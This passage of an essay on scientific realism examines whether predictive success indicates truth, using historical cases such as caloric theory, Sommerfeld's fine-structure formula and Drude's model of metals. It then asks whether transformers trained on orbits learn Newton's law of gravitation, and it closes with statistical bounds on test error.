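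Laudan did not count cases to get his ratio, and later attempts to count have settled little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* describes a random sample of 40 theories, of which Moti Mizrahi found that scientists had abandoned only 15%. But the dispute is over whether the theories they still accept are true. Ludwig Fahrbach objected that the lists of failures come from the first 5% or so of all scientific work, since the amount of research has doubled every 15 to 20 years. Brad Wray answered that a scientist in 1890 or 1950 could have made the same argument.

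Even if false theories outnumbered true ones by six to one among successful theories, that would not show that success is poor evidence of truth. Peter Lewis pointed out in 2001 that the ratio also depends on how rare true theories are. Suppose that 20 theories in 1,000 are true and all of them succeed, while 5% of the 980 false ones succeed by luck. Then 20 true theories and 49 false ones succeed, so most successful theories are false. Success is still evidence of truth in this example, because a true theory is 20 times as likely to succeed as a false one.

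### Giving credit to the working parts

Most realists now answer Laudan by defending only parts of a successful theory. Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos argued in the 1990s that a success supports only the claims that helped to produce it, and that later theories have generally kept those claims. Worrall's version, structural realism, attributes the success to a theory's equations. Fresnel's equations, for instance, imply that glass with a refractive index of 1.5 reflects ((1.5 − 1)/(1.5 + 1))² = 4% of the light that strikes it at a right angle. James Clerk Maxwell's electromagnetic theory gives the same equations, though it describes light as oscillating electric and magnetic fields.

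The caloric theory of heat is a good test of the selective view. Newton had calculated the speed of sound as √(*P*/*ρ*), where *P* is the pressure of the air and *ρ* its density. At 0 °C this gives 280 metres a second, but the true speed is 331. Laplace found the missing factor in 1816. Like many physicists of his time, he treated heat as a fluid, caloric, that cannot be created or destroyed. In his account, compressing air releases hidden caloric, which warms the air. A sound wave compresses the air so briefly that the heat has no time to escape, so the pressure rises more than Newton had assumed.

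Let *c*ₚ and *c*ᵥ be the heat needed to warm the air by one degree at constant pressure and at constant volume. If the pressure changes by d*P* and the volume *V* by d*V* at temperature *T*, the air takes up the heat

d*Q* = *T*(*c*ᵥ d*P*/*P* + *c*ₚ d*V*/*V*).

In a sound wave d*Q* is zero, so d*P*/*P* = −*γ* d*V*/*V*, where *γ* = *c*ₚ/*c*ᵥ. The density rises by the same fraction as the volume falls, so d*P*/d*ρ* = *γP*/*ρ*. The speed of sound is the square root of this, √(*γP*/*ρ*). For air *γ* is 1.40, which gives 331 metres a second.

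The derivation requires that no heat leaves the compressed air, but it works whether heat is a fluid or a form of energy. Physicists could see this at the time. In 1783 Laplace and the chemist Antoine Lavoisier had described heat as either a fluid or a motion of particles and declined to choose between them.

Sadi Carnot, a French engineer, relied on caloric more heavily. In 1824 he compared a steam engine to a water wheel. He thought caloric did work as it fell from the hot boiler to the cold condenser, and that none of it was used up. He concluded that no engine, whether it uses steam, air or anything else, can get more work from a given amount of heat than an ideal reversible engine running between the same two temperatures. He reasoned that a better engine could drive the ideal one backwards to return all the caloric to the boiler and still have work left over, which would be perpetual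 motion.

The conclusion is true, but the proof falsely assumes that all the heat an engine takes in reaches the condenser. If an ideal engine takes in 100 joules of heat at 100 °C and its condenser is at 20 °C, 21 joules become work and only 79 reach the condenser. Rudolf Clausius repaired the proof in 1850 with the principle that heat does not flow from cold to hot by itself.

Carnot's caloric corresponds to something real, the quantity now called entropy, which is heat divided by absolute temperature. An ideal engine that takes in 100 units of heat from a boiler at 373 K releases 78.6 units to a condenser at 293 K, and 100/373 and 78.6/293 both equal 0.268. Carnot's belief that caloric passes through the engine undiminished is true of entropy in this case, much as what Ptolemy believed about an epicycle is true of the Earth's orbit.

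Selective realists disagree about how to treat such a proof. Timothy Lyons would credit whatever assumptions scientists actually used, including Carnot's false assumption that caloric is conserved. Peter Vickers and Mario Alai would not credit an assumption if a weaker claim that follows from it would have been enough to get the same result. Their rule works well for the speed of sound, because "no heat leaves the air" is such a claim. It works less well for Carnot, because Clausius's principle does not follow from the conservation of caloric. The weaker claim that does follow is that an ideal engine passes on some quantity undiminished, which describes a structure without saying what the quantity is.

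### Stanford's objection

The philosopher P. Kyle Stanford objected in 2006 that realists use present science to decide both which parts of a past theory were true and which parts made it succeed. The two sets of parts are therefore bound to match, whatever the real connection between truth and success.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Psillos replies that philosophers can study a theory's derivations to find which parts produced its success, and only then ask whether those parts survived. Laplace and Lavoisier's neutrality about the nature of heat shows that such parts can sometimes be identified before anyone knows which will survive. But Laudan quotes Maxwell's view that the ether was better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in physics. Few people were better placed to judge than Maxwell, yet he credited a part of the theory that physicists later discarded.

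Stanford's objection makes selective realism much less useful for present theories, because a physicist who cannot think of an alternative to an assumption may mistake it for an essential one. The objection does not show that success is unrelated to truth. The safest policy is to withhold belief from any assumption that the derivation clearly does not need, and to expect that some of the others will turn out to be unnecessary too.

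### Sommerfeld's formula

Vickers has listed 20 cases in which false theories apparently made successful predictions. Philosophers generally consider Arnold Sommerfeld's 1916 formula for the energy levels of hydrogen the hardest case for realists.

Three years earlier, Niels Bohr had explained the colours of light that hydrogen emits by assuming that its electron can circle the nucleus only in certain orbits. The atom emits light when the electron drops to a lower orbit, and the light's frequency is proportional to the energy lost. But under high magnification, some of hydrogen's spectral lines are seen to be two or more lines very close together, a pattern called fine structure.

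Sommerfeld let the orbits be ellipses and took account of relativity. A whole number *n* fixes the length of the ellipse and another, *k*, which runs from 1 to *n*, fixes its shape. When *k* = *n* the orbit is a circle. Without relativity, all orbits of the same length have the same energy. With it, the electron becomes heavier as it speeds past the nucleus, and the energy depends slightly on the shape. Sommerfeld's result was

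*E* = *mc*² [1 + *α*²/(*n* − *k* + √(*k*² − *α*²))²]^(−1/2),

where *m* is the electron's mass, *c* the speed of light and *α* a constant of nature, about 1/137. Because *α* is small, this is very nearly

*E* ≈ *mc*² − (13.6/*n*²) × [1 + (*α*²/*n*²)(*n*/*k* − 3/4)],

with the second term in electronvolts, a unit of energy. For *n* = 2, the levels with *k* = 1 and *k* = 2 differ by 0.000045 electronvolts, or one part in 75,000 of the energy that binds the electron.

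In 1928 Paul Dirac published a relativistic quantum theory of the electron. The theory has no orbits, and its electron has spin, an angular momentum of its own that Sommerfeld knew nothing about. Physicists attribute the fine structure to the interaction between this spin and the electron's motion. Yet Dirac's theory gives exactly Sommerfeld's formula, with *k* replaced by *j* + ½, where *j* measures the electron's total angular momentum. The physicist Ralph Kronig called this "perhaps the most remarkable numerical coincidence in the history of physics".

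Many physicists think that Sommerfeld made two mistakes that cancel, leaving out both the electron's wave nature and its spin. One can check this with a relativistic wave equation for a particle without spin, which has *l* + ½ where Sommerfeld has *k*, with *l* running from 0 to *n* − 1. According to *Old Quantum Mechanics by Bohr and Sommerfeld from a Modern Perspective* (2025), the fine structure at *n* = 2 then comes out too large by a factor of 8/3.

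| Theory | Electron as wave | Spin | Spread of the *n* = 2 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sommerfeld, 1916 | no | no | 10.9 gigahertz |
| Wave equation without spin | yes | no | 29.2 gigahertz |
| Dirac, 1928 | yes | yes | 10.9 gigahertz |

Spin then adds or subtracts another ½, so the formula again contains whole numbers, *l* + ½ + ½ or *l* + ½ − ½, as in Sommerfeld's theory. The physicist Stefan Keppeler works this out in detail in *Semiclassical quantisation rules for the Dirac and Pauli equations* and attributes the cancellation to "a freak of nature".

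In *Historical Magic in Old Quantum Theory?*, Vickers thought that the truth of Sommerfeld's assumptions almost certainly could not explain his success. He later changed his mind, and in *Disarming the Ultimate Historical Challenge to Scientific Realism* (2018) he argues that Sommerfeld's theory shares enough structure with Dirac's to explain it. In Sommerfeld's theory, relativity makes the electron's elliptical orbit turn slowly, and this turning plays the same part as spin does in Dirac's. Lawrence Biedenharn had shown in 1983 that a suitable change of coordinates removes the turning from Sommerfeld's theory, and that a parallel change removes the spin from Dirac's.

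Vickers also objects that spin is not a separate ingredient of Dirac's theory, so nobody can remove it to see what error remains. He considers Keppeler's calculation inconclusive because it uses an approximation midway between classical and quantum physics. But the spinless wave equation in the table is a full quantum theory for particles that really have no spin, and the ½ from the wave still matters there. The shared structure may explain why the two ½s always cancel, but it does not show that either omission was harmless.

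Whichever explanation is right, Sommerfeld's theory succeeded only in predicting the energies. Keppeler notes that Sommerfeld's formula gives the wrong number of states at each energy. The theory also did not settle which jumps between levels occur. Vickers cites a count of six versions between 1916 and 1926 with different rules for these jumps, none fully accurate. The theory failed for ordinary helium, which has two electrons. Even the energies are slightly wrong, in Dirac's theory as well as in Sommerfeld's. In 1947 physicists found that two *n* = 2 levels that should coincide are about 1.06 gigahertz apart, a tenth of the spread in the table.

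### Drude's electrons

A simpler case of cancelling errors comes from metals. Metals that conduct electricity well also conduct heat well, and the thermal conductivity divided by the electrical conductivity and the temperature is about 2.4 × 10⁻⁸, in standard units, for most of them. In 1900 Paul Drude explained this by treating the electrons in a metal as a gas of tiny balls that bounce off fixed atoms. In his theory,

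thermal conductivity = ⅓*v*²*τC* and electrical conductivity = *Ne*²*τ*/*m*,

where *v* is the electrons' typical speed, *τ* the time between collisions, *C* their heat capacity, *N* their number per unit of volume, and *e* and *m* their charge and mass. The unknown *τ* drops out of the ratio, which comes to 1.1 × 10⁻⁸. Drude's published figure was closer to the measurements, at 2.2 × 10⁻⁸, because he had also made a mistake of a factor of two.

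Pizzochero compares this theory with the quantum theory of metals that Sommerfeld published in 1928, which predicts a ratio of 2.44 × 10⁻⁸. For copper at room temperature, Drude's value for *v*² is about 185 times too small and his value for *C* about 84 times too large. Correcting only the speed makes the predicted ratio 84 times too high, and correcting only the heat capacity makes it 185 times too low. Correcting one of a theory's errors can therefore make its predictions worse, as with the navigator who replaced only the sandglass.

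Pizzochero concludes that coincidence can be a proper explanation of a theory's success, and doubts that structural realism can explain this case, because the equations for *v* and *C* both changed. "Coincidence" is perhaps too strong. In the quantum theory, only about one electron in a hundred can take up heat, but those few have about a hundred times the energy that Drude assumed. Both errors come from the same ratio, so they largely cancel in every metal and at every temperature. Drude was also right that electrons carry both the heat and the current; otherwise *τ* would not drop out.

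Drude's electron model failed when physicists tested it against heat capacity, as Kepler's vicarious hypothesis had failed when he tested it against latitudes. According to the model, free electrons should have raised the heat capacity of copper by about half, but measurements showed no such increase.

### Kirchhoff's contradictory assumptions

In 1882 Gustav Kirchhoff published a theory of how light spreads after passing through an opening in a screen. He assumed that in the opening, the light wave and its rate of change are the same as they would be without the screen, and that both are zero just behind the solid part of the screen. These assumptions contradict each other, because if a wave and its rate of change across a patch of surface are both zero there, the wave must be zero everywhere. There should then be no light in the opening.

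The theory nevertheless predicts diffraction patterns very well. For green light with a wavelength of 0.0005 millimetres and a slit 0.1 millimetres wide, it predicts that the first dark bands will be 0.29° to either side of the centre, which is where they appear. The theory's assumptions cannot all be true, so their truth cannot explain the accuracy of its predictions.

Physicists can remove the contradiction by keeping only the assumption about the wave, or only the one about its rate of change. This gives two consistent theories, which differ from each other and from Kirchhoff's only in a factor that depends on the angle *θ* at which the light leaves the slit. The factor is cos *θ* in one, 1 in the other, and the average of the two in Kirchhoff's. At 0.29° the three factors agree to about one part in 80,000, but at 60° they are 0.5, 1 and 0.75. The contradiction therefore makes almost no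 difference at the small angles where Kirchhoff's theory predicts accurately.

The consistent versions of Kirchhoff's theory still falsely assume that the screen does not disturb the light near the edges of the opening. This disturbance affects only a small part of a slit 200 wavelengths wide, so the error is small. It affects most of a slit one wavelength wide, which makes the method unreliable there. Kirchhoff's success therefore supports the claim that light spreads as a wave with a particular wavelength, which determines the angles of the dark bands, but not his account of what happens at the edge of a screen.

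### A rule with no mechanism

In the 1760s and 1770s the German astronomers Johann Titius and Johann Bode publicised a rule for the planets' distances from the Sun, in units of the Earth's distance:

*a* = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ.

Venus has *n* = 0, the Earth *n* = 1, and so on outwards. For Mercury one has to leave out the second term.

| Body | Rule | Actual distance | Discovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.4 | 0.39 | ancient |
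| Venus | 0.7 | 0.72 | ancient |
| Earth | 1.0 | 1.00 | – |
| Mars | 1.6 | 1.52 | ancient |
| Ceres | 2.8 | 2.77 | 1801 |
| Jupiter | 5.2 | 5.20 | ancient |
| Saturn | 10.0 | 9.54 | ancient |
| Uranus | 19.6 | 19.2 | 1781 |
| Neptune | 38.8 | 30.1 | 1846 |

The Titius-Bode rule gave the distances of Uranus and Ceres from the Sun to within about 2% before either was discovered, but it put Neptune 29% too far out. No mechanism had suggested the numbers in its formula (0.4, 0.3 and 2), so nobody could say in advance how far the pattern should continue.

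Before Uranus was discovered in 1781, each known planet was between 1.4 and 3.4 times as far from the Sun as the one inside it. That pattern would put the next planet after Saturn between 13 and 33 AU from the Sun, and a random guess in that range would have had about a 4% chance of coming as close to Uranus's actual distance as the rule did. The rule's success with Ceres is less impressive, because anyone who assumed equal ratios between the distances of Mars, a missing planet and Jupiter would have made nearly the same prediction, √(1.52 × 5.20) = 2.81 AU.

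The effect of a success on a claim follows from a rule of probability:

odds after the success = odds before × (chance of the success if the claim is true ÷ chance if it is false).

The success with Uranus could thus make the odds that the pattern continued about 25 times higher. That made it reasonable to search for a planet between Mars and Jupiter. But if the odds had started at 1 to 1,000, which is generous for a formula that somebody found by playing with numbers, they would have risen only to 1 to 40. People also try many such formulas and remember the few that work.

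A mechanism helps because it connects a prediction with other evidence. Urbain Le Verrier predicted Neptune's position from its effect on Uranus, using Newton's law, which astronomers had already tested on the Moon, the planets and comets. Observers in Berlin found Neptune within 1° of the predicted place. But Le Verrier had placed it too far from the Sun, at 36 times the Earth's distance, and given it about twice its true mass. A heavier planet farther away disturbs Uranus in much the same way, so the observation confirmed Newton's law and the predicted direction but not the planet's distance or mass.

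### How much success supports

The same rule of probability applies to each claim in a theory separately. If a prediction was equally likely to succeed whether a claim was true or false, its success does not change the odds that the claim is true. Laplace's result therefore gave no support to the idea that heat is a fluid, although it strongly supported the claim that a sound wave heats the air it compresses. Vickers thinks Sommerfeld's success should have raised confidence in his equations a great deal and in his orbits only somewhat, since no physicist in 1916 could have fully separated the two. This seems right, and it means that reasonable people will sometimes believe false things on good evidence.

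Recent defences of realism allow for this. *Small-r realism* (Norton 2025) argues that evidence can support a scientific claim very strongly without guaranteeing it. *Scientific Realism* (Lyons 2025) defends a "Socratic" version, on which scientists seek truth but need not believe they have reached it. Norton's position fits the cases better, because the strength of the evidence varies so much between them.

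Predictive success supports a theory most strongly when calculations based on several different phenomena agree. Around 1910 the French physicist Jean Perrin compared 13 ways of finding the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance (2 grams of hydrogen, for example). These included methods based on the jiggling of grains in water, the blue of the sky and the decay of radium. The results all lay between 6.0 and 7.5 × 10²³. Two errors might cancel in one calculation, as they did in Drude's, but if atoms did not exist, separate errors in most of the 13 would have had to produce nearly the same number. Most of the remaining sceptics soon accepted that atoms were real.

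## Whether networks trained on orbits learn the law of gravitation

Researchers who train a network on simulated orbits build the law of gravitation into the simulation. They can therefore check, without waiting for a later theory, whether a network that predicts the orbits accurately has learned that law or calculates the positions another way.

### Early networks with helpful assumptions

In *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* (2018), Iten, Metger and colleagues gave a network the directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth and trained it to predict later directions. The network had to compress each observation into two numbers, update them by adding a constant for each week, and compute the new directions from the result. The data were 3,665 simulated weekly observations covering Copernicus's lifetime, with circular orbits for Earth and Mars.

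After training, the two numbers were combinations of the angles of the Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun. Iten and colleagues compare this with Copernicus's conclusion, but the result depended heavily on the rule that each number changes by a constant amount every week. Mars sometimes moves backward as seen from the Earth, so adding a constant each week can't reproduce its direction. Seen from the Sun, a planet on a circular orbit advances steadily, by 3.7° a week for Mars and 6.9° for the Earth.

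Without their eccentricities, Ptolemy's deferent and epicycle for Mars combine the same two steady motions as Copernicus's system, so an astronomer could read the network's numbers as either system. A later network in *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024) dealt with gravity directly. It stored combinations of a body's distance and the rate at which that distance changes.

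In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) recovered the law of gravitation from 30 years of NASA data on the positions of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons). Their network calculated a force between each pair of bodies. They built two of Newton's laws of motion into it: a body's acceleration is the force on it divided by its mass, and two bodies pull on each other equally and in opposite directions. They did not give it the masses or the formula for the force.

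Lemos and colleagues then applied symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to the forces the network had learned. Of more than 100 million candidates, Newton's *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*² had the best balance of accuracy and simplicity. It predicted the orbits better than the network, whose predicted orbits strayed from the true ones within months. When they replaced the network with the formula and fitted the masses again, the average error in the masses fell from 9.1% to 1.6%.

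The masses were least accurate for bodies that hardly disturb any others, such as Mercury and Venus, which have no moons. A planet's own mass cancels out of its acceleration, so its path around the Sun gives no information about its mass.

### A transformer trained on ten million solar systems

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a 109-million-weight transformer without building in Newton's laws of motion. A transformer is a general-purpose network that predicts the next item in a sequence from the items before it. The training data came from 10 million simulated solar systems, each with one to ten planets and a star of between half and five times the Sun's mass. The sequences gave the planets' positions at intervals of a week or six months. The simulation included the gravitational pull between each planet and its star but not between planets.

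The researchers divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so that the network predicted a bin instead of a number. Together the bins spanned 100 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, so each was about 0.014 of that distance wide.

On held-out solar systems, the network's predictions had an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means predictions no better than always guessing the average. Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet had not moved. A hundred steps ahead, it was about 1,000 times smaller.

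### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues tested how the network learned new tasks from a few examples. In Newtonian mechanics, the positions, velocities and masses of the bodies at one moment, together called the state, determine how the bodies will move. A network whose inductive bias matches Newton's theory should therefore treat two situations with similar states alike, even in a new task.

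In a simpler experiment of theirs, a walker starts at position 1 and moves along a line of five positions. The sequences "right" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2. Suppose researchers label each position 0 or 1 at random, then further train an already trained network on a few sequences labelled by where they end. If the network keeps track of position, it must give those two sequences the same label. Over many random labellings, it should also often give different labels to sequences that end in different places.

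For orbits, the procedure has five steps:

1. Invent a quantity to predict by taking a random weighted sum of the numbers in the state.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 examples of that quantity.
3. Let the copy predict the quantity for held-out trajectories.
4. Repeat this for 100 invented quantities, with a fresh copy each time.
5. For many pairs of trajectories, measure how close the copies' two predictions are, and compare the result with that of a simple model given the true state.

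The test measures which trajectories the network treats as similar. It has no single correct answer, because 100 examples allow many rules. The transformer often gave similar predictions for orbits with very different states, and different predictions for orbits with nearly the same state.

### Five formulas for one force

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the network to predict the force on a planet. For the planets of our solar system, they scaled the forces so that the strongest in each orbit was 1, and gave the network 1% of them. Its predictions for the rest were poor. The test was fair because the scaling removes the masses, so the network only had to find the direction of the Sun and how the pull weakens with distance.

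In a larger test, the researchers fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the gravitational force in 10,000 simulated systems, each with one star and one planet. They then took five samples of 1,000 predictions and ran a symbolic regression on each sample.

| Sample | Formula for the force (up to a constant factor) |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/*r* + *m*₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) |
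| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/*m*₁)) |
| 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^*m*₂)) |
| Newton's law | *m*₁*m*₂/*r*² |

Three of the five formulas omit the distance *r*, so they make the force constant along the orbit. On a real orbit with an eccentricity of 0.5, the planet is three times as far from its star at one end as at the other, and the force varies ninefold.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructed a different law for each sample. That goes slightly too far, because all five samples came from the same fine-tuned network, which is a single fixed function. When no short formula fits well, a search tends to return a different one each time. The table better supports the conclusion that the network's forces followed no simple law. The search method recovered Newton's law all five times from a comparison model, which had the true state and estimated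 each force from the two most similar examples it had been given, so the method does not explain the failure to recover the law from the network.

The comparison model, however, had the advantage of being given the planet's mass, which could not be determined from the path alone. The researchers partly made up for this by giving the network two true forces from each test system. They also trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses circling their common centre, where the motions do reveal the masses. That transformer's formula, *m*₁/e^*r*, was also wrong, although it did weaken with distance.

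The last test used three large language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, a model received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. The prompt described the planet as orbiting a sun but labeled the forces only as "outcomes". Most of the predictions were poor. In the formulas fitted to o3's and Gemini's predictions, the force was proportional to one of the masses and did not depend on distance.

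This small test measured whether the models recognised gravitation in an unlabelled column of numbers, and their training texts certainly included Newton's law. A newer benchmark, *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), tests whether language models can state the laws of invented worlds. In one of its printed examples, set in a two-dimensional world with gravity, the model wrote a working program in which the force falls as 1/*r*, the two-dimensional counterpart of Newton's 1/*r*². A single example gives no success rate, but it shows a language model doing more than repeating the textbook formula.

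### Bins, noise and memory

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the transformer's failure to design choices, beginning with the bins. The transformer represents each bin by a list of 768 numbers that start out random. The lists for neighbouring bins are therefore no more alike at first than those for distant bins, and the network has to learn the order of the bins from the data.

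Liu and colleagues tested how well the network released by Vafa and colleagues had learned a map of space. They used a linear probe, a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers that is fitted to reproduce a chosen quantity. The best probe of the lists of numbers representing the bins recovered the coordinates with an *R*² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit appeared as a blurred cloud. Liu and colleagues argue that a network cannot calculate a force that depends on distance without a good map of space.

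But an *R*² of 0.86 over this range means a typical error of about 11 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, which is more than Saturn's distance. The network's predictions were far more accurate. Bins that planets seldom visit may account for some of the error, but the network probably also stored positions in a form that a weighted sum cannot recover, a possibility that Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Their experiments with simple waves confirm that the bins made learning harder, since doubling the number of bins required about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. It is less certain that the poor map is why the network lacked the force law.

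Researchers can give the network ordinary coordinates instead of bins. But when it forecasts many steps ahead, it has to use its own predictions as input, and small errors build up until the predicted planet falls into the Sun or flies away. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so the network learned to predict well from slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, ordinary coordinates gave better predictions than bins for every size of training set. Without noise, they could do worse than bins on large training sets, which may be why Vafa and colleagues had found bins better.

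Even with both changes, the network did not encode the force precisely until its context, the number of past positions it can use, was also changed. The table gives the *R*² of linear probes for two kinds of quantity in the redesigned networks.

| Quantity | Context of 2 steps | Context of 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitational force | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Size, shape and direction of the ellipse | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

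The network encoded the ellipse that Kepler's first law describes when it had a long context, and the gravitational force when it had a context of two. Contexts of intermediate length gave intermediate results.

### Why two positions call for a force

Newton's laws make it possible to calculate a planet's next position from its last two. If the time between positions is Δ*t*, then approximately

next = 2 × present − previous + (Δ*t*)² × acceleration.

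The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last is the effect of gravity. Liu and colleagues used units in which the acceleration is 1/*r*² towards the Sun, and a time step of 0.2. If a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 is now at (1, 0) and was previously at (0.9801, −0.1987), a straight line would take it to (1.0199, 0.1987). Gravity pulls it back by 0.2² × 1 = 0.04, to (0.9799, 0.1987), which is close to the true position of (0.9801, 0.1987). A network given only two positions has to produce that 0.04 correction, which it can do by computing the force, whereas a network given 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue along it.

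Liu and colleagues present a short context as a general assumption that contains little physics. However, they chose a context of two positions because they knew that Newton's law needs two. Two were enough only because the central body had the same mass in every orbit in their data. Two positions give a planet's location and velocity, but not the strength of its star's pull. With the stars of varying mass that Vafa and colleagues used, the network would have needed at least three positions.

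### The ellipse gave better forecasts

The long-context network, which encoded the ellipse, predicted distant positions more accurately than the one that encoded the force. Liu and colleagues attribute this to its greater resistance to noise, and a rough calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that each position on the circular orbit above is wrong by 0.001. Calculating the planet's speed from two positions then typically gives an error of √2 × 0.001/0.2, or 0.7%. This changes the calculated period by about 2.1%, so after one revolution the planet is 0.13 from its predicted position, 130 times the original error. An ellipse fitted to 100 positions averages out most of these errors.

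Training adjusts a network's weights only to reduce the error of its predictions. For one planet orbiting a fixed star, the ellipse and the force law give exactly the same orbit, so even perfect data on such orbits could not favour the force law. With imperfect data, the network that encoded the ellipse made better long-range forecasts, so an engineer choosing between the two networks on that basis would have discarded the one that encoded the force.

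Kepler had a similar difficulty with Mars, because he could not detect the error in his substitute model from longitudes at opposition and had to use latitudes. The corresponding step for networks is to add motions that an ellipse predicts wrongly. Liu's commentary on the experiments, *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, recommends training on more varied tasks, because geometry that works for planets fails for chaotic motion, while Newton's laws cover both. A passing star would be enough to distinguish the two methods. If it changed a planet's velocity halfway through the 100 positions, an ellipse fitted to all of them would mix two different orbits, whereas the force rule would need only two positions from after the encounter.

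### Does fine-tuning reveal what a network has learned?

Fine-tuning changes the network being tested, so a poor result may come from the fine-tuning rather than from a gap in what the network had already learned. *The Observer Effect in World Models: Invasive Adaptation Corrupts Latent Physics* (2026) raises this concern in its title.

Other results from Vafa and colleagues give some support to the objection. They trained a transformer on 20 million games of Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on a board. Its preferred next move was legal 99.9% of the time. On the probe, where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer with no training on Othello games scored 0.71 and 0.84. The probe therefore showed no benefit from training on the games, but when the researchers fine-tuned both transformers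 to predict which colour had more discs, the trained one was right 96% of the time and the untrained one 75%.

The probe is still useful, because across the five types of network in the study, those with better probe scores generally did better on new tasks, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.97 depending on the task. Vafa and colleagues also note that people use large pretrained networks mostly by adapting them to new tasks, so how a network adapts matters regardless of what its weights contain. Their results are strong evidence that the orbit network did not apply Newton's law when given a new task, and weaker evidence that it contained nothing like the law.

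The Othello experiments also suggest that such networks learn only as much about a system as their original task requires. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the board from the moves, the reconstructions were often wrong, but they frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true board.

### Does decoding a quantity show that the network uses it?

A linear probe shows that a quantity can be read from a network's internal numbers, but not that the network's predictions depend on it. In *The Objective Decides*, Liao and Cao (2026) tested for this dependence with a swap test. They trained a network to predict a pendulum's motion and found the direction in its internal numbers that encodes energy. They then replaced the energy value for one swing with the value from another and let the network finish its prediction.

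The probe had recovered the energy with an *R*² of 1.00, but the correlation between the change in energy and the change in the prediction was −0.01, so the swap had essentially no effect. For a planet moving under gravity, the probe's *R*² was 0.80 and the correlation was −0.02. This makes sense because a network that already has the position and velocity does not need the energy to find the next position. When Liao and Cao attached an output trained to give the pendulum's turning point, which does depend on energy, the correlation rose to 0.97.

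In another experiment, Liao and Cao compared twelve networks, some of which relied on a misleading shortcut in their training data. The probe recovered the relevant quantity perfectly from all twelve. On new data where the shortcut no longer worked, six failed, and the swap test identified which. But the swap test can miss things, as Liao and Cao note, because networks often store a quantity in several places and overwriting one copy leaves the others. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) similarly notes that in networks that generate video, the layers from which physical information is easiest to decode need not be the ones that most affect the result.

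Liu and colleagues relied on linear probes, so they did not show directly that their two-step network uses the force. Adding and subtracting three successive positions gives the acceleration, so a probe might assemble the force from the network's inputs and its finished prediction, even if the network never calculated the force on the way. But probes recovered the force much less precisely from the long-context network, which also predicted well, so accurate prediction does not guarantee a precise reading. It is also harder to see how a two-step network could predict accurately without the force than how a pendulum network could do so without energy. A swap test on the force would be better evidence than either argument. *Physics Steering* (2025) reports broadly similar experiments on Walrus, a large network trained on physical simulations. Researchers inject an encoded concept into the network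 and observe how the simulation changes.

### Is the ellipse a false account or a shallower one?

According to the plain-language summary of *From Kepler to Newton*, the long-context network uses a method that "does not reflect the true physical mechanism". In a commentary, however, Liu defends the network as a valid model of the world, comparing it to how people judge where a ball will land without solving Newton's equations.

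These descriptions are compatible. An ellipse correctly describes the path of a single planet but does not explain what keeps the planet on it, so it is more like the Babylonian rule for Venus than Ptolemy's system. The long-context network is therefore a poor example of an accurate model built on a false explanation. It encodes a true but narrow regularity, which no longer holds when a third body pulls noticeably on the planet.

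It is less clear what the original network had learned. The full title of Liu's commentary states that transformers learn Kepler's laws, but Liu and colleagues found the ellipse in networks they had redesigned, with ordinary coordinates and noisy training. They tested the network from Vafa and colleagues only for its map of space. That network might have encoded ellipses in a form nobody has yet decoded, or it might have learned a collection of rules that each work for some orbits. Vafa and colleagues prefer the second explanation.

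## What a network's test score guarantees and what it leaves open

The transformer in the orbit experiments predicted orbits in held-out solar systems almost perfectly, but it did not apply Newton's law when researchers gave it a new task. A good test score supports an exact claim about a network's future errors. That claim holds however the network works inside, but only for cases like those in the test.

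### How far the measured error can be from the true one

Suppose that a network makes errors at some true rate over all the cases it could meet, and that a developer measures the rate on *n* held-out cases. If the cases are independent, the chance that the two rates differ by more than *ε* is at most 2e^(−2*nε*²), as the statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963. Setting this chance equal to a small number *δ* and solving for *ε* gives

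*ε* = √(ln(2/*δ*) / 2*n*).

The measured rate therefore lies within *ε* of the true one with probability at least 1 − *δ*. For 10,000 cases and *δ* = 0.05, ln(2/*δ*) is 3.69. Dividing by 20,000 gives 0.000184, whose square root is 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. If the network gets 3% of the test cases wrong, its developer can be 95% confident that the true error rate is between 1.6% and 4.4%. The margin is 4.3 points with 1,000 cases and 0.14 points with a million.

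The formula has no term for the number of weights or for the mechanism behind the data, so it applies equally to a network with billions of weights and to the Babylonian rule for Venus. It does depend on three conditions:

- The developer must fix the network before the test. Anyone who tests many networks and keeps the best is partly selecting for luck. Replacing 2/*δ* with 2*k*/*δ* corrects for this if there are *k* networks and the developer fixes them all in advance. For 1,000 networks, the margin rises only from 1.4 to 2.3 points.
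- The test cases must be independent. One heatwave covers many neighbouring weather stations, so a thousand readings may amount to only a few independent cases.
- The test cases must come from the same source as those the network will meet in use.

### A different mix of cases

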